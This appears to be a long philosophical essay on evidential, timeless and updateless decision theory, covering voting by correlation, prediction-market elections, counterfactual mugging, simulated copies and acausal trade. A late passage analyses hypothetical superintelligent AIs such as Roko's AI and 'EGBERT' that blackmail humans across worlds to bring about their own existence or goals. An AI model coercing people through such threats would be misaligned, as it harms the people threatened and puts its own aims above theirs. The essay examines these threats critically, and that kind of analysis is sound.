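The fullest academic argument for voting based on correlation relies on evidential decision theory. In *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a voter in New Jersey in 2020 knows that the better candidate has well over a 99% chance of carrying the state. Her vote will almost certainly change nothing, but it is evidence about how similar people will vote in states where the race is close, so she can expect a better result if she votes than if she doesn't. The paper cites findings that people's votes correlate with those of the demographic groups they identify with. It also cites psychological research in which people tended to estimate how common a choice was more accurately when asked what they would choose themselves.

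According to the paper, polls can make a single vote worthless as evidence, but they can also make it informative by showing that other voters weigh the same factors as you. Its answer to the worry about opponents is much the same as Nesov's, that turnout on the two sides is unlikely to balance exactly. It also accepts the odd implication that someone who votes more or less at random, but has always happened to pick the loser, should vote for the worse candidate. A timeless agent with that record has no reason to do so, because the record doesn't come from reasoning she shares with the electorate. But she also can't use the demographic evidence as it stands, since a shared background can make two people vote alike without making them reason alike.

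*Newcomb's Paradox of Voting*, a post on Henry Shevlin's website, illustrates this difference with a story. Forecasters phone to tell you that you are the perfect "bellwether voter", meaning that in 99% of their simulations and past races, your party wins if such a person votes and loses otherwise. It is raining, the polls close in 25 minutes, most votes are already in, and you don't live in a swing state. A causal agent stays home and an evidential agent goes out to vote. The advice for a timeless agent depends on why the forecasters' model works, which the story leaves open. The model uses everything from education to hair colour and star signs. If it picked you out because tens of millions of people weigh up rain and politics as you do, you have a reason to vote. If you are only a good indicator of the result, you don't. Those millions also haven't had the forecasters' call, so if the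 call is what persuades you to vote, you are no longer reasoning as they do.

Some people think voters already reason like this. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* cites the familiar reply to non-voters, "If everyone thought that way democracy would fall apart", and interprets it as a claim about people who think like you. The post also tries to explain why almost nobody volunteers to pay extra tax, even among those who want their own taxes raised. Its explanation is that no large group is already inclined to pay more, so your decision to pay would not be linked to the decisions of many others.

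Several readers weren't persuaded. One called the familiar answer a rationalisation because it refers to "everyone" rather than the narrow group who think alike, and added that voting is normal while paying extra tax isn't. Another argued that voting has ordinary causal effects, since turnout figures are public and influence whether people vote next time. The post's defender replied that one vote hardly changes those figures, and doubted that people would behave very differently if the figures came out only after the polls had closed. A third reader compared most of the electorate to rocks painted with "Vote" or "Don't vote". Rocks with the same word always agree, but they aren't choosing anything, so a thoughtful voter isn't choosing for them. A New Zealander agreed with the post, but only for people who follow the same decision procedure, and had applied the idea to a party called TOP after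 guessing that over 30% of its potential voters might reason that way.

Other writers consider linked voters much further away. One Swede, who had never voted in a parliamentary election, recently decided to start because an infinite universe would contain people just like him whose democracies depend on their voting. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* adds that with enough linked agents, an act that is unlikely to matter here becomes reasonably likely to make a large difference somewhere. Suppose that each vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding its election, and that 600 million linked people vote in separate elections. On average, ten of their votes will be decisive, and there is only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that none will be. This may appeal to someone who dislikes long odds. But all 600 million also spend time and effort on voting, so the ratio of expected benefit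 to effort is the same as for one person. Some of them may also be voting on different questions.

None of this is necessary to justify voting if the stakes are high enough. *Casting the decisive vote* reports estimates of the chance of deciding an election that range from about one in the square root of the number of voters to one in 10^2,659. For the American presidential election of 2008, a detailed statistical model put the average voter's chance at one in 60 million. If the better candidate were worth an average of $100 to each of 300 million people, a vote would be worth an expected $500 to the country, and an altruist who followed causal decision theory would have a good reason to cast it. In a very close race, a vote's estimated effect can even be higher on causal reasoning than when linked voters are treated as making a shared choice. If a candidate wins by a single vote, then on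 causal reasoning each of her voters made the whole difference, whereas 1,000 linked voters made that difference together. Yudkowsky complained in Shulman's thread that causal decision theory therefore makes either nobody responsible for an election or millions of people each solely responsible for it.

### Clamzoria, where the vote comes last

In Alexander's story, the people of Clamzoria think it silly to judge a president before she has done the job, so they hold the election on the last day of her term. Each voter approves or disapproves of her. Officials count the votes and announce the result, and then everybody forgets about it.

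A prediction market chooses the president. Before the term begins, the central bank issues bonds for each candidate. Each bond pays one dollar for each percent of voters who approve of that candidate at the end of the term, so it pays $63 if 63% approve. Traders buy and sell the bonds, and the candidate whose bonds have the highest price on the first day takes office. The bank cancels the other candidates' bonds and refunds the traders. A candidate with unpopular ideas can win if traders expect voters to be happy with the results four or five years later.

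Readers soon found weaknesses in the market. One quoted a version of the rules in which the bank bought back losing candidates' bonds at their current price. A trader who already held some of a hopeless candidate's bonds, bought at $1, could offer everyone else $2 for theirs. He would break even on the new bonds and double his money on the old ones. Alexander agreed that this was a flaw. Another reader noticed that an industry could buy enough bonds to install a president who had promised it subsidies. The subsidies could more than cover its losses on the bonds.

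This arrangement closely resembles Newcomb's problem, with the market in place of the Predictor and putting a president in office in place of filling the box. By the time voters choose, the term is over, and they cannot change who governed them. Suppose a departing president who has governed badly offers every voter $10 to approve of her. On causal reasoning, a selfish voter should take the money because the president is leaving anyway, much as he should take both boxes. But if traders had foreseen that voters would accept, they would have paid high prices for the bonds of any candidate likely to offer bribes. A public that wants good presidents therefore needs to be disposed to disapprove honestly of bad ones, even after their terms have ended.

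Clamzoria is less puzzling than the boxes for two reasons. First, its elections repeat, so traders can look at how voters behaved last time, and an honest vote today improves the choice of later presidents through ordinary causation. Second, the traders are forecasting a whole electorate. In a country with 10 million voters, one person changes the final payment on a bond by a thousandth of a cent, which no trader would notice. The individual voter is therefore in the same position as Jane. Her honesty matters to the forecast only if many others share her reasoning, and the market doesn't make them share it.

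The system ends with Lord Bloodholme, who promises that if he wins he will make himself dictator for life, hold sham elections and kill his opponents. The traders believe him. Since a sham election would give him 100% approval, his bonds rise to nearly $100 and he wins in a landslide. He keeps his word and holds one sham election to pay the bondholders. The forecast was accurate, but the official count no longer depended on what the voters thought of him.

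## Possible selves as an electorate

An agent who follows updateless decision theory gives weight to real people who reason as she does and also to people who don't exist, such as the version of herself who would have existed if a coin had landed the other way. She picks one policy for all of them and keeps giving the others weight after she learns which one she is. The objection is that her merely possible selves can outvote her in the one world she knows to be real, so she could knowingly give up her money, or even her life, to benefit someone who never existed.

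### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest superintelligence that predicts people's choices, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so it asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so you couldn't have committed to paying, and you will never play it again.

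Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. But you know the coin landed tails. If you update on this, heads has probability zero and paying is worth −$100. Nesov stipulates that nothing else in reality depends on your decision. He also makes the coin deterministic, so that almost no branch of a many-worlds universe contains a version of you who collects the $10,000.

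The self who benefits can be very improbable. If the coin had a 99% chance of landing tails, paying would still have the higher expected value, by $1, since 0.01 × $10,000 is $100 and 0.99 × $100 is $99. The loss can also be terrible. With a fair coin, an updateless agent accepts any loss on tails that is smaller than the gain on heads. One of Nesov's readers imagined that Omega might have explained how to build a safe superintelligence on heads, but asks you to murder 15 people on tails. In another reader's version, Omega would have filled ten universes with whatever humanity would want on reflection, and now asks you to destroy this one. Someone objected that if you seem to hear such a request, you have more likely gone mad, but by the same reasoning you should have doubted your sanity as soon as Omega appeared.

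*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), a post that argues for updating, states the underlying complaint that the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist, so it is hard to see why anyone should decide as though it might.

This makes paying Omega harder to defend than paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. William MacAskill holds that if you are certain what each option will bring, you should take the one that brings the most, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. A hitchhiker who pays the driver after reaching town seems to violate it. Soares disagrees, arguing that if the driver predicts perfectly, nobody can reach town and then fail to pay, just as nobody can defect while her exact copy cooperates. On his view, the hitchhiker never had the option of being in town with her money. That defence doesn't work for Nesov's game, because Omega asks for $100 whenever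 the coin lands tails, so a person's refusal is consistent with everything she has seen.

Some of Nesov's readers tried to make paying seem natural. One described a lottery in which two $100 tickets remain, one of which wins $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you, and it loses. Several people agreed that you owe Bob $100. But Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth keeping, and the story does not specify that he would have withheld the winnings from someone unwilling to repay a loss.

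The case for paying seems stronger in a symmetrical version of the game, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. People who pay on both results always end up with $9,900, and people who refuse on both get nothing. But the payer profits in the real world, because the reasoning that leads her to pay on tails would also have led her to pay on heads. She can accept the deal without caring about any merely possible self, so it gives her no reason to pay in the original game.

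### Which theories pay

*Towards a New Decision Theory* models the game as a short computer program that takes the result of the toss as input and tracks the agent's money. On tails, the program runs the agent's decision procedure and subtracts $100 if the output is "pay". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of that procedure and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". The agent weights each run by one half and chooses the output with the highest total. She never reduces the weight of the heads run to zero, so she pays. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

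An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In another of the post's examples, she predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. The policy with the best average score gives red a probability of one half at first and four ninths after one red ball, as ordinary updating would. Her prediction after a red ball doesn't affect her score in the cases where the first ball was white, so she can ignore those cases. But in counterfactual mugging, what she does on tails determines what she receives on heads. A possible self therefore matters to her decision only if what happens to that self depends on what she does.

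The objection applies directly to updateless decision theory and to the policy-selecting form of functional decision theory. It is less clear whether it applies to the original timeless theory. In July 2009, Yudkowsky had no general theory under which an agent would pay, but he thought a satisfactory theory should have that result, because an agent who expected many such problems would modify itself to pay. When Wei Dai published the updateless theory a few weeks later, Yudkowsky congratulated him on perhaps having solved the problem and called the consequences startling.

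Later readers disagreed about what the timeless theory recommends in counterfactual mugging. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, its answer seems undefined. In *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, a 2010 thread, one user calls the theory underspecified and reports that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay, while others were sceptical. A discussion of a variant with alien abductions, also titled *Counterfactual mugging*, explains that you can do this by including in the graph the world where the coin landed the other way. But the theory doesn't produce such a graph naturally, and the graph shows what the agent cares about instead of what is real.

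The 2010 paper supports the same conclusion. Yudkowsky writes that every faithful instance of the computation works out which output leads to the best attainable state of the universe, and returns that output. If the coin landed heads nowhere in the universe, the best attainable state is one where the agent keeps her $100. So the original theory most plausibly recommends refusing to pay, and the objection doesn't apply to it. A timeless agent would pay if she believed, as modal realists do, that the other possible worlds exist, and if she cared about the people in them. But giving up money for someone she thinks is real is much less strange than giving it up for someone she thinks doesn't exist.

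### Counting votes and adding up gains

None of these theories uses majority rule, although the word "outvote" suggests it. Suppose a policy affects three equally likely selves. Two would gain 1 unit each, and the third would lose 10. The selves would vote two to one for the policy, but if each has a weight of 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8, so an updateless agent rejects it. In the biased coin case, 99 of 100 equally likely selves lose $100 each and one gains $10,000. The selves would vote 99 to one against paying, but the total is +$100, so the updateless agent pays.

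These theories add up weighted gains because they are rules for maximising expected value. A majority vote would be a poor substitute, because its result depends on how finely you divide the possibilities. Suppose the self who would lose 10 also rolls a die, and you count it as three selves, one each for a low, middle and high roll. The vote is now three to two against the policy, although nothing important has changed. The weighted total is still −8, because each of the three selves has a third of the original weight.

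Majorities can also go round in circles. Yudkowsky describes ten selfish agents who divide a pie by majority vote and never settle on a division. Whichever coalition wins, some of its members can do better by joining the people it left out. As one of his readers showed, three agents are enough. Consider three policies that share 100 units among the selves A, B and C:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
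| First | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Second | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Third | 55 | 45 | 0 |

A and C prefer the second policy to the first, A and B prefer the third to the second, and B and C prefer the first to the third, so an agent who followed the majority would never find a best policy. With equal weights, each policy totals 100, so an agent who goes by the totals can choose any of the three.

In a real election, nobody knows how to compare one citizen's gain with another's, which is one argument for giving each citizen a single vote. But selves who run the same computation have the same preferences, so their gains can all be measured on one scale.

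Given the same input, an agent's possible selves can't disagree about how to vote, because they run the same computation and so give the same output. In counterfactual mugging, only the self who sees tails votes, because Omega asks for money only on tails. The self who would have received the $10,000 makes no choice. An updateless agent is therefore more like a trustee for several people than an electorate. The objection is then that the trustee sacrifices the only beneficiary who exists for the sake of one who doesn't.

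### Which selves count

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai counts as a relevant self any program whose output is logically connected to the agent's, not just exact copies. A program with different code counts for whichever questions it always answers the same way as the agent, whether that is all of them or only some. A program might even depend on just the first binary digit of the agent's answer.

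Two people can also share a computation even if their circumstances differ. In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman asks whether Norman should. If each replaces the name with "I", they are asking the same question and may work out the answer in the same way. If two computations might not match, Yudkowsky adds a variable to the graph for whether they do.

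A doubtful match gets less weight. Suppose Omega's prediction comes from a computation that matches yours with probability g and otherwise has nothing to do with you. Paying in counterfactual mugging is then worth 0.5 × $10,000g − 0.5 × $100, so it is the better policy when g exceeds 1%, and even a doubtful match can be enough.

People who resemble you may also want different things. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* examines a proof that an evidential agent does best, judged from before the experiment, if she doesn't let the number of copies affect her beliefs. The proof assumes that other people are in her exact situation if and only if they act as she does, and that she cares about their gains as much as her own. But people in different situations may act alike, and a selfish agent may not care about a stranger who reasons as she does. If the selves have different preferences,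 she again needs a way to compare their gains.

The outcome can even determine which selves exist. Nesov imagines distant rooms, numbered on the outside from 1 to 5, where any copies of you all write the same whole number on a blackboard. A room contains a copy only if its number is within 1 of the number you write. If you write 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If your policy is to write 7, all the rooms are empty. An election needs a list of voters before the vote, but here the list depends on the result. Nesov takes such cases as a reason to think of the agent as the algorithm rather than as any of the people who carry it out.

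### Whether a simulator could swamp the others

If every instance counts equally, someone with enough computing power might try to control the result by making more instances. A LessWrong commenter suggested a test case in which Omega asks for $101 on tails and gives only $100 on heads. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But suppose that on heads Omega predicts your choice by simulating you twice, and each simulation believes the coin landed tails.

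When you receive the request, you could be the original or either simulation. You will lose money on average if you decide whether to pay by counting the same $100 once for each simulation. If you give each possibility a probability of one third, there is a two-thirds chance that you are a simulation whose payment will earn the original $100. Double counting then makes paying seem to be worth (2 × $100 − $101)/3 = $33, and this figure approaches $100 as the number of simulations grows.

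The updateless calculation avoids this mistake. It averages what the original receives in the two worlds, giving each world a weight of one half. The simulations receive nothing, so adding more of them doesn't change the result. Copies can still dominate the total if they have something to gain or lose and the agent adds up their gains and losses, as she could with the distant blackmailer's million copies. She can prevent this by averaging over the instances in each world, but then she has to regard the punishment of a million copies as no worse than the punishment of one.

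An agent can also accept a guaranteed loss if it counts its instances when assigning probabilities and then counts the payoffs from all their linked choices. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a pair of bets for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails. For illustration, suppose that on Sunday she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. She accepts because the expected gain is $1.50. At each waking she can take another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she counts every waking equally, she gives tails a probability of two thirds. She also knows that if she accepts once, she will accept at both wakings, so tails would bring her $12. The expected gain is about $1.67, so she accepts again. Together, the bets lose her $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

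The post still defends her. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she wakes without having committed herself, she thinks tails is more likely and has no special reason to defer to Sunday's point of view. An updateless agent doesn't need to commit, because it always chooses from the earlier point of view. The loss shows that changing one's point of view between bets loses money, but not that the earlier point of view is the right one to keep.

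### One member or the whole class

The critic who attacked acausal exchange on LessWrong in 2010 thought the approach might rest on a fallacy. You are one member of the class of computations that match yours, but if you identify yourself with the whole class, you will imagine that your decision is responsible for what the other members do. The critic insisted that each of us is "someone in particular, not someone in general", and is in only one world even without knowing which.

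A defender asked how an instance could tell itself from all the others. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, two exact copies of a program are in identical rooms, each with a whiteboard, and whatever one copy writes, the other writes too. One of Carlsmith's readers remarked that a copy could draw both rooms on its whiteboard but couldn't point out which one it was in. The critic answered that the distinction is logical and doesn't depend on anyone being able to detect it. That seems right, since two identical coins are still two coins.

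The defender's question doesn't help much with counterfactual mugging. The person Omega asks for money has seen that the coin landed tails, so she can tell herself apart from the self who would have won. But if Omega predicts by simulating the request, a person who sees tails might be a simulation in a world where the coin landed heads, and paying would earn the original $10,000. If she gives this a probability of one half and cares about the original, paying is worth an expected $4,950, even by causal reasoning after the toss.

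Other defenders say that the agent is the computation, not any one of its instances. Soares compares someone who has an exact copy to someone about to look at the result of a quantum coin toss. Until the person and her copy see different things, he says, there is no further fact about which of them she is. If a creature ten light years away follows the same decision procedure as Soares, he would say that the procedure determines what both of them do, not that he controls the creature.

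Soares can agree with much of what the critic said, because on his view no individual controls another. He needs only the claim that their outputs match. Schwarz suggests a way to reason about this without identifying anyone with a mathematical object. An agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A, instead of supposing that a function has a different output. That is an ordinary supposition about a person, and it could be true.

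An agent needs only matching outputs to cooperate with her copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because she receives a million dollars herself. In counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 would go to someone else, in a world that isn't real. She needs a reason to care about that, and calling the other person an instance of herself doesn't give her one. One of Soares's readers said that he would mind being killed and replaced by an identical copy, although for the purposes of decision theory the copy would be him. Others thought this preference came from an illusion about the self, but even if it does, a person could hold it without contradicting herself. The critic was wrong to dismiss links between choices, but right that belonging to a class doesn't give a person the interests of the whole class.

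### How much the agent should forget

The weights also need a source. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of one half used to calculate the $4,950 come from, since they describe a time before the toss. An updateless agent takes them from a point of view that leaves out the result. But in Nesov's game you learn about the offer and the result together, so you never knew about the game without knowing how the coin had landed.

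Carlsmith thinks this is a serious problem, although he doesn't think the duty to pay is absurd in itself. He would happily pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and he suspects that much of the argument about whether paying is "rational" is verbal, since everyone agrees that it is good to be a person who pays. He also sees why others would stop short of a policy that requires them to blow up the world to deter an alien invasion they know has already begun. He is more troubled that he can't tell what such theories recommend.

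In his version of counterfactual mugging, a digit of pi replaces the coin. This makes it harder to say that you are paying for the sake of a real person in another branch or possible world, because a world where that digit is different is logically impossible. Paying looks best only if you set aside a mathematical fact while remembering what Omega is like and how its game works.

Carlsmith asks how far back such forgetting should go. You could return to what you believed as a child, but you knew very little then and may have belonged to a religion you now reject. You could go back to before your birth and imagine a soul about to enter some world at random. But then you have to decide whether the soul knows basic logic, and what probability it assigns to being born as a square circle. If you instead imagine a much more intelligent version of your younger self, you have to decide what it knows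 and has forgotten.

Even after settling on a point of view, you would still have to find the policy that looks best from it. You might pay the driver who rescues you from the desert, or refuse to get into his car so that your younger self would have had a reason not to go there. Carlsmith's last suggestion is that you might carve the desert into statues of square circles, then burn yourself at the stake as an offering to the average of all logically impossible gods. His point is that an agent who accepts certain losses has given up a simple rule that would have excluded such policies, and needs something to replace it. He doesn't claim that any theory recommends the last one.

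The worry is greatest for the most general form of the updateless theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory* takes Tegmark's ensemble of mathematical structures as the default setting. An agent would need preferences about all of mathematics, and would try to improve the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. Wei Dai says this requires solving two open problems: how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics, and how to translate vague human preferences into preferences about mathematical structures. Until someone solves them, nobody can say with confidence what such an agent would do about Carlsmith's gods.

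Nesov's partial answer is that an agent should forget only as much as she needs to coordinate with the others involved, and should reason from what they all know about one another. In counterfactual mugging, the selves on heads and tails could both know the rules and the odds of the toss but not the result, which gives each a weight of one half. This would give the agent a reason to ignore the coin's result without forgetting logic or returning to her childhood beliefs. But Nesov accepts that the right amount of forgetting differs between groups of agents, so his answer doesn't provide a single point of view from which she could choose one policy for every situation she might face.

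## Whether the scenarios leave out most possible worlds

An agent who gives weight to worlds other than her own has to consider all of them, including those no one has written a story about. The story of TOM and EGBERT has only one blackmailer, and the trade in poems and proofs has only one partner. If other possible agents would reward her for doing the opposite of what the blackmailer or partner wants, she will be misled by a calculation that leaves them out.

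Mitchell Porter, the LessWrong critic who compared acausal exchange to a shared delusion, raised this problem in LucasSloan's *Open Thread September, Part 3* (2010), a general discussion page on the site. Another user, Will Newsome, had asked him why acausal trade wouldn't be a good idea. Porter's answer relied on four claims:

1. For every possible world where a simulation of you exists and your act has a certain result, there is, "to a first approximation", another where it has the opposite result.
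2. For every world that contains a simulation of you, there are many more where the simulated person differs from you in small or large ways.
3. Near any world where your trading partner keeps its side of the deal, there are others where it breaks the deal, gains by breaking it, or suffers for keeping it.
4. Nothing you do here has any causal effect on another possible world.

Supporters of timeless decision theory accept the last claim, because they rely on matching choices rather than causes. Porter thought the other three showed that an acausal deal looks sensible only if you consider one world and ignore its neighbours.

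Newsome had already conceded that the number of potential trading partners is enormous. But he argued that people choose among an enormous number of possible futures whenever they make a plan, and do so with unreliable brains, so a much more capable mind might manage the same with trading partners. However, someone planning a journey can ignore most possible futures because experience has taught her which ones are likely, and nobody has experience of other universes.

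Simulations that differ from you weaken the scenarios less than Porter suggests. Suppose a million simulated people resemble you but decide in a different way. They will do the same things whether you pay or refuse, so their gains and losses cancel out when you compare the two options. They mislead you only if you mistake them for people who share your choice, because you will then overestimate what your decision achieves.

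Partners who break the deal are more of a problem. *Acausal trade*, an explanatory page on LessWrong, considers an agent that plans to back out after the other side has committed itself, and replies that the plan would gain nothing because a sufficiently intelligent partner would foresee it. This addresses cheating by a partner you have already picked out, but you would still need to decide how to weigh worlds with honest partners against worlds with cheats.

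In the trade of poems for proofs, you give up 1 unit by writing the poems, and an honest partner gives you 3 in return. Let h be the probability that the distant agent is honest, and m the probability that it hates poetry and will make you 3 units worse off for writing any. Otherwise it is a cheat and does nothing. Your expected gain from writing the poems is 3(h − m) − 1, which is positive only if h exceeds m by more than one third. If half the possible partners are honest and half are cheats, you gain 0.5 units on average. If half are honest, but only 30% are cheats and the other 20% hate poetry, you lose 0.1 units on average.

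It may not even be clear which world a story is about. In a comment on owencb's *Counterfactual trade* (2015), gjm asks what it means to talk about the counterfactual world where two people's positions are reversed. Suppose a white slave owner in the United States in the early nineteenth century is wondering how to treat his slaves. gjm doubts that any possible world resembles ours except that the owner and the slave have changed places. If several very different worlds roughly fit the description, the owner can imagine either a merciful master or a vengeful one and reach whichever conclusion he prefers.

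Simulating the other party wouldn't solve this problem. One LessWrong user argued this when discussing whether people could communicate with other universes by simulating their inhabitants. If you choose which minds to simulate based on what you already believe about those universes, you learn nothing new about them, and if you choose any other way, you will predictably mislead yourself. TOM could model EGBERT in perfect detail and still not know whether agents like EGBERT outweigh their rivals.

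### EGBERT-2 and Pascal's other gods

The commenter who invented EGBERT also gave it a rival, EGBERT-2, which has made a trillion simulations of TOM too but wants something different from them. If TOM believes in EGBERT because every possible world exists, it must also believe in EGBERT-2, EGBERT-3 and so on. The commenter asks why TOM should obey one of them and not another, and suspects that any attempt to deal with agents in other universes will fail for this reason.

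Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that you should try to believe in God, because belief brings an infinite reward if God exists and you lose little by believing if he doesn't. But Pascal considered only the God of his own culture. A different god might punish Christians, or reward people who believed only what they had evidence for. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason just as Pascal did.

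LessWrong users have proposed their own alternatives to Roko's AI. One might punish you for failing to prevent the first AI from existing. Another might punish you for wasting time on the subject, and a third might reward you for it with coupons for unlimited free ice cream. The stranger in Pascal's mugging could also be a malevolent magician who tortures people for paying him. One commenter thought he was much more likely to buy a gun with the money and come back to rob the house.

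The comparison with Pascal isn't exact. An infinite reward gives belief in even a very improbable god infinite expected value, so a simple expected-value calculation can't choose between gods. But if the threats are finite, halving a blackmailer's probability halves its contribution to TOM's expected loss. TOM can therefore compare EGBERT with its rivals if it can estimate their probabilities.

It also matters whether the rivals' demands are different or opposite. If EGBERT wants poems and EGBERT-2 wants proofs, TOM can satisfy both. If, as before, TOM loses 10 by meeting a demand and 1,000 by being punished, he should obey any blackmailer whose probability of existing is above 1%, however many others there are. Adding rivals helps TOM only if it makes each one less likely. For example, if 1,000 equally likely blackmailers have a combined probability of 50%, each has a probability of 0.05%,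 and none is worth obeying. But if EGBERT-2 will punish TOM for obeying EGBERT, the threats can cancel out even when both blackmailers are quite likely to exist.

### Two blackmailers with opposite demands

In the main reply to Porter, a user called cousin_it pointed out that opposite effects don't have to balance once you weight the worlds. A calculation shows how close to balance they would have to be.

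Suppose that one blackmailer exists with probability p and demands an act that costs you 10. Another exists with probability q and demands that you refrain. Each imposes a loss of 1,000 on anyone who disobeys it, and your policy has no influence on whether they threaten you. Your expected losses are:

- obeying the first: 10 + 1,000q
- obeying the second: 1,000p

You should obey the first only if p − q exceeds 0.01.

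| p | q | Expected loss from obeying the first | Expected loss from obeying the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 10 | 50 |
| 5% | 3% | 40 | 50 |
| 5% | 4% | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 5% | 60 | 50 |

If each blackmailer threatens a loss of 1,000, you can ignore both as long as p and q are roughly equal. You should obey the first only if p exceeds q by more than the loss from obeying divided by the threatened loss, so the required difference shrinks as the threat grows. If each threatens a loss of one billion, any difference above one in a hundred million is enough. Porter claimed only that the worlds balance to a first approximation, which is rarely precise enough to rule out such a small difference.

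The margin could not keep shrinking if there were a limit on how bad an outcome could be. If the largest possible loss is 1,000, giving in to a demand that would lose you 10 always requires a margin of at least 1%. One worried LessWrong user thought that the probabilities probably favoured obeying Roko's AI, even if they were below 2%, 1% or 0.1%. A margin of 0.1% would easily justify losing 10 to avoid a loss of a billion, but not to avoid a loss of 1,000.

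The probabilities could also be much smaller than that. According to another commenter, someone asked Soares whether a superintelligence could reduce the chance that it would carry out such a threat to below one in 10^24, and he answered, "Flatly: yes." At that probability, even without a rival blackmailer, you should pay 10 only if the threatened loss exceeds 10^25.

If every instance of TOM counts equally, extra copies magnify any existing gap between p and q. Suppose that EGBERT has a prior weight of two in a trillion and EGBERT-2 has one in a trillion, and that each makes a trillion copies of TOM. The weighted totals are then about 2 for EGBERT, 1 for EGBERT-2 and 1 for the case where neither exists. This makes p 50% and q 25%, so TOM should obey EGBERT. If copies don't raise TOM's credence, p − q remains one in a trillion and TOM should ignore both. If the prior weights were equal, p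 and q would be equal under either rule.

### What could tip the balance

cousin_it said that the effects needn't balance, under a proposal to weight each world by how much the agent cares about it. cousin_it was a little sceptical of the proposal, though it seemed to work in simple problems. Porter rejected it but still accepted that the effects might not balance. If weights are only degrees of caring, a victim could escape by caring very little about worlds that contain blackmailers, while someone who happened to care most about those worlds would have a reason to pay.

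Simplicity might be a less arbitrary basis for weighting worlds. One common proposal gives a world whose shortest description has n binary digits a weight of 2^−n, so each extra digit halves the weight. The worried user argued along similar lines that an AI that punishes people for not helping it is more likely than one that punishes them for obeying the first. The user also thought that the exact reverse of an AI's goals would usually be more complicated than the goals. For example, an AI might want to fill the universe with watery planets, and it is hard to say what the reverse of that would be.

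Reversing a goal can be easy, though. If a program calculates how good each outcome is, adding one minus sign will make it prefer the worst. "Punish those who refuse" is no shorter than "punish those who obey". So simplicity favours EGBERT only if EGBERT has a simpler reason for making its demand than its rival has for opposing it.

Suppose the rival does need one more binary digit, so q is half of p. If p is one in a million, p − q is one in two million. That is much too small to justify paying when the threatened loss is 1,000, but it is fifty times the required margin when the loss is one billion. However, the length of a description depends on the programming language. If switching languages adds 20 digits to one description and none to the other, their relative weight changes by a factor of about a million. A one-digit advantage is therefore poor evidence that EGBERT deserves more weight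 than its rival.

Many different agents might also want the same thing. When the 1,000 blackmailers, with a combined probability of 50%, each had a different demand, none was worth obeying. If they all made the same demand, refusing would carry an expected loss of 500, and TOM should obey and lose 10 instead. The worried user thought that people could predict at least one such shared demand. Nobody can foresee a strong chess program's moves, but we can expect it to value a queen above a pawn, just as we can expect a future AI to want to exist.

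The worried user's opponent replied that each possible AI would want *itself* to exist, and that helping one makes the others less likely. The user answered that very similar AIs might regard one another as the same being, and that all the AIs without human values might form a coalition. The opponent saw no reason for such a coalition, since those AIs would probably differ from one another as much as from an AI that shared our values. This exchange was about AIs that humans might build, whereas TOM can't change how likely EGBERT is to exist, because EGBERT either already exists in its own universe or doesn't exist at all.

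Shared aims could also count against paying. Another user expected agents to ally against anyone who sets out to frustrate other agents' preferences. The rule of opposing such agents is simpler than most particular reasons for harming someone, so agents who can't communicate might settle on it more easily. The worried user's opponent added that giving in to the agents most inclined to extortion gives others an incentive to make counter-threats. If a victim paid EGBERT, EGBERT-2 would then be more likely to threaten her too, which would raise q.

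Fame might also create an imbalance. More people have heard of Roko's AI than of its rivals, and the worried user suggested that this makes it a Schelling point, an option that people who can't communicate tend to choose because it stands out. A blackmailer gains only from victims who can guess its demand, so a famous demand might attract more blackmailers than an obscure one. The opponent answered that what largely ignorant humans find striking would have very little effect on which AI comes to exist. The worried user replied that it might still affect how an existing AI behaves. Fame wouldn't help EGBERT, though, because nobody knows what EGBERT wants.

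### No effect, or an effect of unknown sign

Porter's first claim could mean that the opposite effects cancel exactly. Matching each world with an opposite isn't enough to show this. You can match the multiples of ten one by one with the other whole numbers and never run out of either, yet 90% of the numbers from one to a million aren't multiples of ten. In the same way, an infinite collection could contain an opposite for every world where obedience is beneficial, and the total weight of those opposites could be nine times that of the worlds they match, or one ninth of it.

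The claim could also mean that you have no idea which effect is larger. If you have no information that favours either blackmailer, it is reasonable to set p equal to q. The expected effects then balance exactly, but only because you know so little. An act whose effect is equally likely to be good or bad has an expected value of zero, as does an act that you know has no effect, so you have the same reason to keep your 10 in either case.

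The difference matters when you can learn more. Suppose an act is equally likely to gain you 1,000 or lose you 1,000. You should be willing to give up as much as 500 to find out which, because you could then act only if you would gain. If you knew that the act did nothing, that information would be worthless. So if Porter is right only in the sense that we can't tell which worlds weigh more, it might be worth trying to find out.

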